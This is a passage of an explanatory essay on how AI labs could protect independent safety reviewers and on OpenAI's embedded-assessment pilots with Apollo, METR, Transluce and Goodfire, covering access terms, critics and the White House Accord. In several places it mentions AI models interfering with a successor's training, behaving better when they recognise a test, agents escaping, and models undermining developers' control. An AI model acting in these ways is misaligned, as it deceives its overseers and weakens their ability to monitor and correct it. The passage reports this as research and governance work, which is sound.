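His main example is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its leaders serve 14-year terms that end at different times, so one president can't replace them all at once. A president can remove them only for cause, which generally means misconduct or neglect, not a disagreement over policy. The bank also pays its costs from the interest on government bonds it owns, so it doesn't depend on Congress for a budget. These protections make it hard for a president to demand a quick economic boost before an election.

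Caputo wanted OpenAI to give similar protection to its Preparedness team and its Safety Advisory Group, the committee that advises on releases. The company would not be able to remove members freely, the board would have to approve their appointments, and a separate fund would pay for their work. Both groups would report directly to the board.

Fixed, overlapping terms could make a committee much more independent. If a committee had five members with five-year terms and one term ended each year, a chief executive would need three years to appoint a more compliant majority. The members of OpenAI's group serve for one year, so its chief executive can replace them all within a year.

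A protected fund wouldn't have to be enormous. If 20 reviewers cost $10 million a year, a fund that earned 4% a year would need $250 million to pay for them permanently, and more to cover rising salaries and computing time. The fund shouldn't own shares in the lab, because the reviewers could then reduce their own budget by delaying a valuable launch.

The same protections would help a bad reviewer keep her job. Someone who understood models well when she was appointed might also understand little about them by the end of a fourteen-year term. Caputo accepts that independent reviewers would slow a lab down and use money that could have gone into useful products. He also notes that US courts have become less willing to let Congress protect agencies from the president.

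How well a removal rule protects safety staff depends on who applies it. OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 had broken its policies. A rule allowing dismissal only for cause would therefore have helped them only if someone other than their managers had to judge the evidence.

The bigger weakness is that a company's owners can change its rules. A president who wants to abolish the central bank's protections needs Congress to change the law, whereas a board can rewrite a company policy at its next meeting. If the directors refuse, whoever can appoint directors can replace them. The owners could also keep every promise to individual reviewers but close their team, or leave the team in place and give the important reviews to someone else.

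OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but he returned within days under a new board. The directors who dismissed him had the formal authority to do so but could not make the decision last.

A lab could make its promises harder to reverse by giving someone outside management a veto over changes to them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust might be able to hold such a veto, since its members have no financial interest in the company and gain influence over it with time. Reviewers could also have contracts that entitle them to several years' pay if the lab closes their team. The owners could still close the team, but they would have to pay to do so. Caputo thinks that internal protections may not be enough and that labs would still need outside regulation.

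### Why outside testers want to work inside

Outside testers used to receive a model mostly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving them access much earlier. Apollo studies whether AI models secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

A model can cause harm inside the lab long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the lab's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. A tester who gets only the finished model can't examine those procedures. Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo argues that testing final models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

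Apollo wants embedded assessors, meaning staff of an outside organisation who work inside a lab with continuing access to its systems or people. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host such assessors and give them an employee's access. Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. He spoke of "employee-like access", according to the NPR article *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, republished by Boise State Public Radio.

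### The terms at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations that would take part: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gave each a different job.

| Organisation | Subject | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including copies saved during training, with training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
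| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's tests missed | Saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | A report, subject to redaction, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
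| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Models' internal workings, for monitoring and debugging training runs | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Much of this is material that outsiders rarely get. METR may choose what to investigate within the training run. Apollo may question copies of a model saved at different stages of training, which could show when a bad behaviour began. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 500 working days in all. METR's team for the Hugging Face investigation had three people and six days on site, so at most 18 working days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had so much material that it gave a large share of the analysis to AI agents.

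Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms on money. Transluce accepts no payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. This removes one reason to please OpenAI, but Transluce still hopes to do a larger assessment there in early 2027. OpenAI can decide whether to invite it back, as the factories in Gujarat could once decide whether to rehire their auditors.

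Goodfire has a different relationship with OpenAI, one that the blogger thezvi thinks looks much like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he also repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that mainly helps developers debug their training runs is doing safety research more than independent review.

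Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab has good reasons to keep out a foreign agent or someone with shares in a competitor. But it could also use this power to turn away a harsh critic, and the public would find it hard to tell why that person was rejected.

### Who may speak to whom

Apollo's staff may talk only to authorised OpenAI employees. OpenAI selects these employees, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform the company before having a substantive conversation.

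Apollo may not be able to publish what it hears even in an authorised conversation. If an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless it finds independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs, or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since the engineer could be wrong. But an employee who wants to tell an assessor about a problem can't do so privately unless OpenAI has already chosen her, and she may worry about her job if OpenAI learns that she tried.

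OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact something merely because it looks bad. However, the intellectual property exception could cover almost anything about how OpenAI trains a model.

Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results. Models in internal use can be among the most dangerous, as Apollo argues, so the public may get the least information about the models for which it would be most useful. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get more, because it receives the full, unredacted report. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access.

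### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers think these terms break Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (in the article that Boise State Public Radio republished) that the assessments have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Most employees can use their company's Slack and aren't limited to a list of approved colleagues.

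Slack matters because staff often mention problems there before anyone writes a report. In the Hugging Face case, messages from May and June might show what people thought when they first saw agents escape. But any company's Slack also contains personal matters, legal advice and secrets unrelated to safety. OpenAI could let assessors read only the channels where staff discuss the training run or monitor under study.

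METR had asked for more, writing in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was now quietly abandoning. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing it. But Transluce, which has no such dispute, also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

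OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot but a weaker one of the promise, which was about an employee's access in general.

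The blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but makes what may be the most important criticism, that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will study models, training and tests, but nobody will do the kind of audit that Ruth did. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, so cost is unlikely to explain the omission. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closer to such an audit, since OpenAI intends to include information on how test results influence release decisions.

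### Apollo's complaint in December

The argument over access became public within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering one part of a model's training, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start. He said Apollo had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Chen was also disappointed that someone had tried to influence the outcome while the two sides were still talking.

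Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to judge who is right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also covers the dispute and reports Nightingale's warning that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

One of the four claims Apollo agreed to assess is that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control. Records from one large training run could provide good evidence about that run. Another claim is that no model has tried to undermine that control during internal use. To assess this, Apollo needs records of what models did when OpenAI's staff used them. If OpenAI provides only the training records, Apollo will have to leave the question open.

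Apollo has the right to publish the questions it couldn't answer and explain why. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These rights make a narrow assessment more useful, because readers can tell whether an assessor found nothing or was unable to look. They also give OpenAI a reason to grant more access, since a report full of refusals would be embarrassing.

Researchers have started developing common standards for such reports. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched an organisation called AVERI in January 2026. Its founding framework defines four levels of assurance for AI audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind have also described a test in which the company cannot see the outside evaluator's questions, so developers cannot train a model on the answers.

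### Reports without the power to stop

None of the four organisations has stop authority under the terms announced so far. Even an assessor who found strong evidence that a model was trying to escape would have to persuade someone at OpenAI to act. Gujarat's auditors also depended on someone else to act, but a government agency backed them. At OpenAI, the closest equivalent is the board's Safety and Security Committee.

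Timing may also be a problem, because Apollo's four months are slightly longer than the 110 days that typically separate major models. OpenAI could train, use and release another model before Apollo finishes its work. An assessor who sees an urgent danger needs to be able to warn the committee the same day, without waiting for the final report. The lab could also promise to pause briefly whenever an assessor gives such a warning, while still making the final decision itself.

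### The White House Accord and the European Code

OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, ITPro reported. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the Accord is voluntary, a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a public promise.

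OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. That is a smaller commitment than Altman's, because an assessor could examine a few controls without having an employee's access to anything else. When OpenAI announced the pilots, it mentioned the Accord but not Altman's promise, which thezvi takes as a sign that the company is retreating from that promise.

The European Union's Code of Practice has more legal weight than the Accord. As Gomez and colleagues explain, a company that signs the Code must make someone responsible for assessing whether its risk management works, and the board or an equivalent body must receive the results. But the company decides whether to use its own auditors or an outside firm, and how to organise their work. It could choose auditors who read only policies and signed forms, and such auditors would have approved the September release at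 Ruth's lab.
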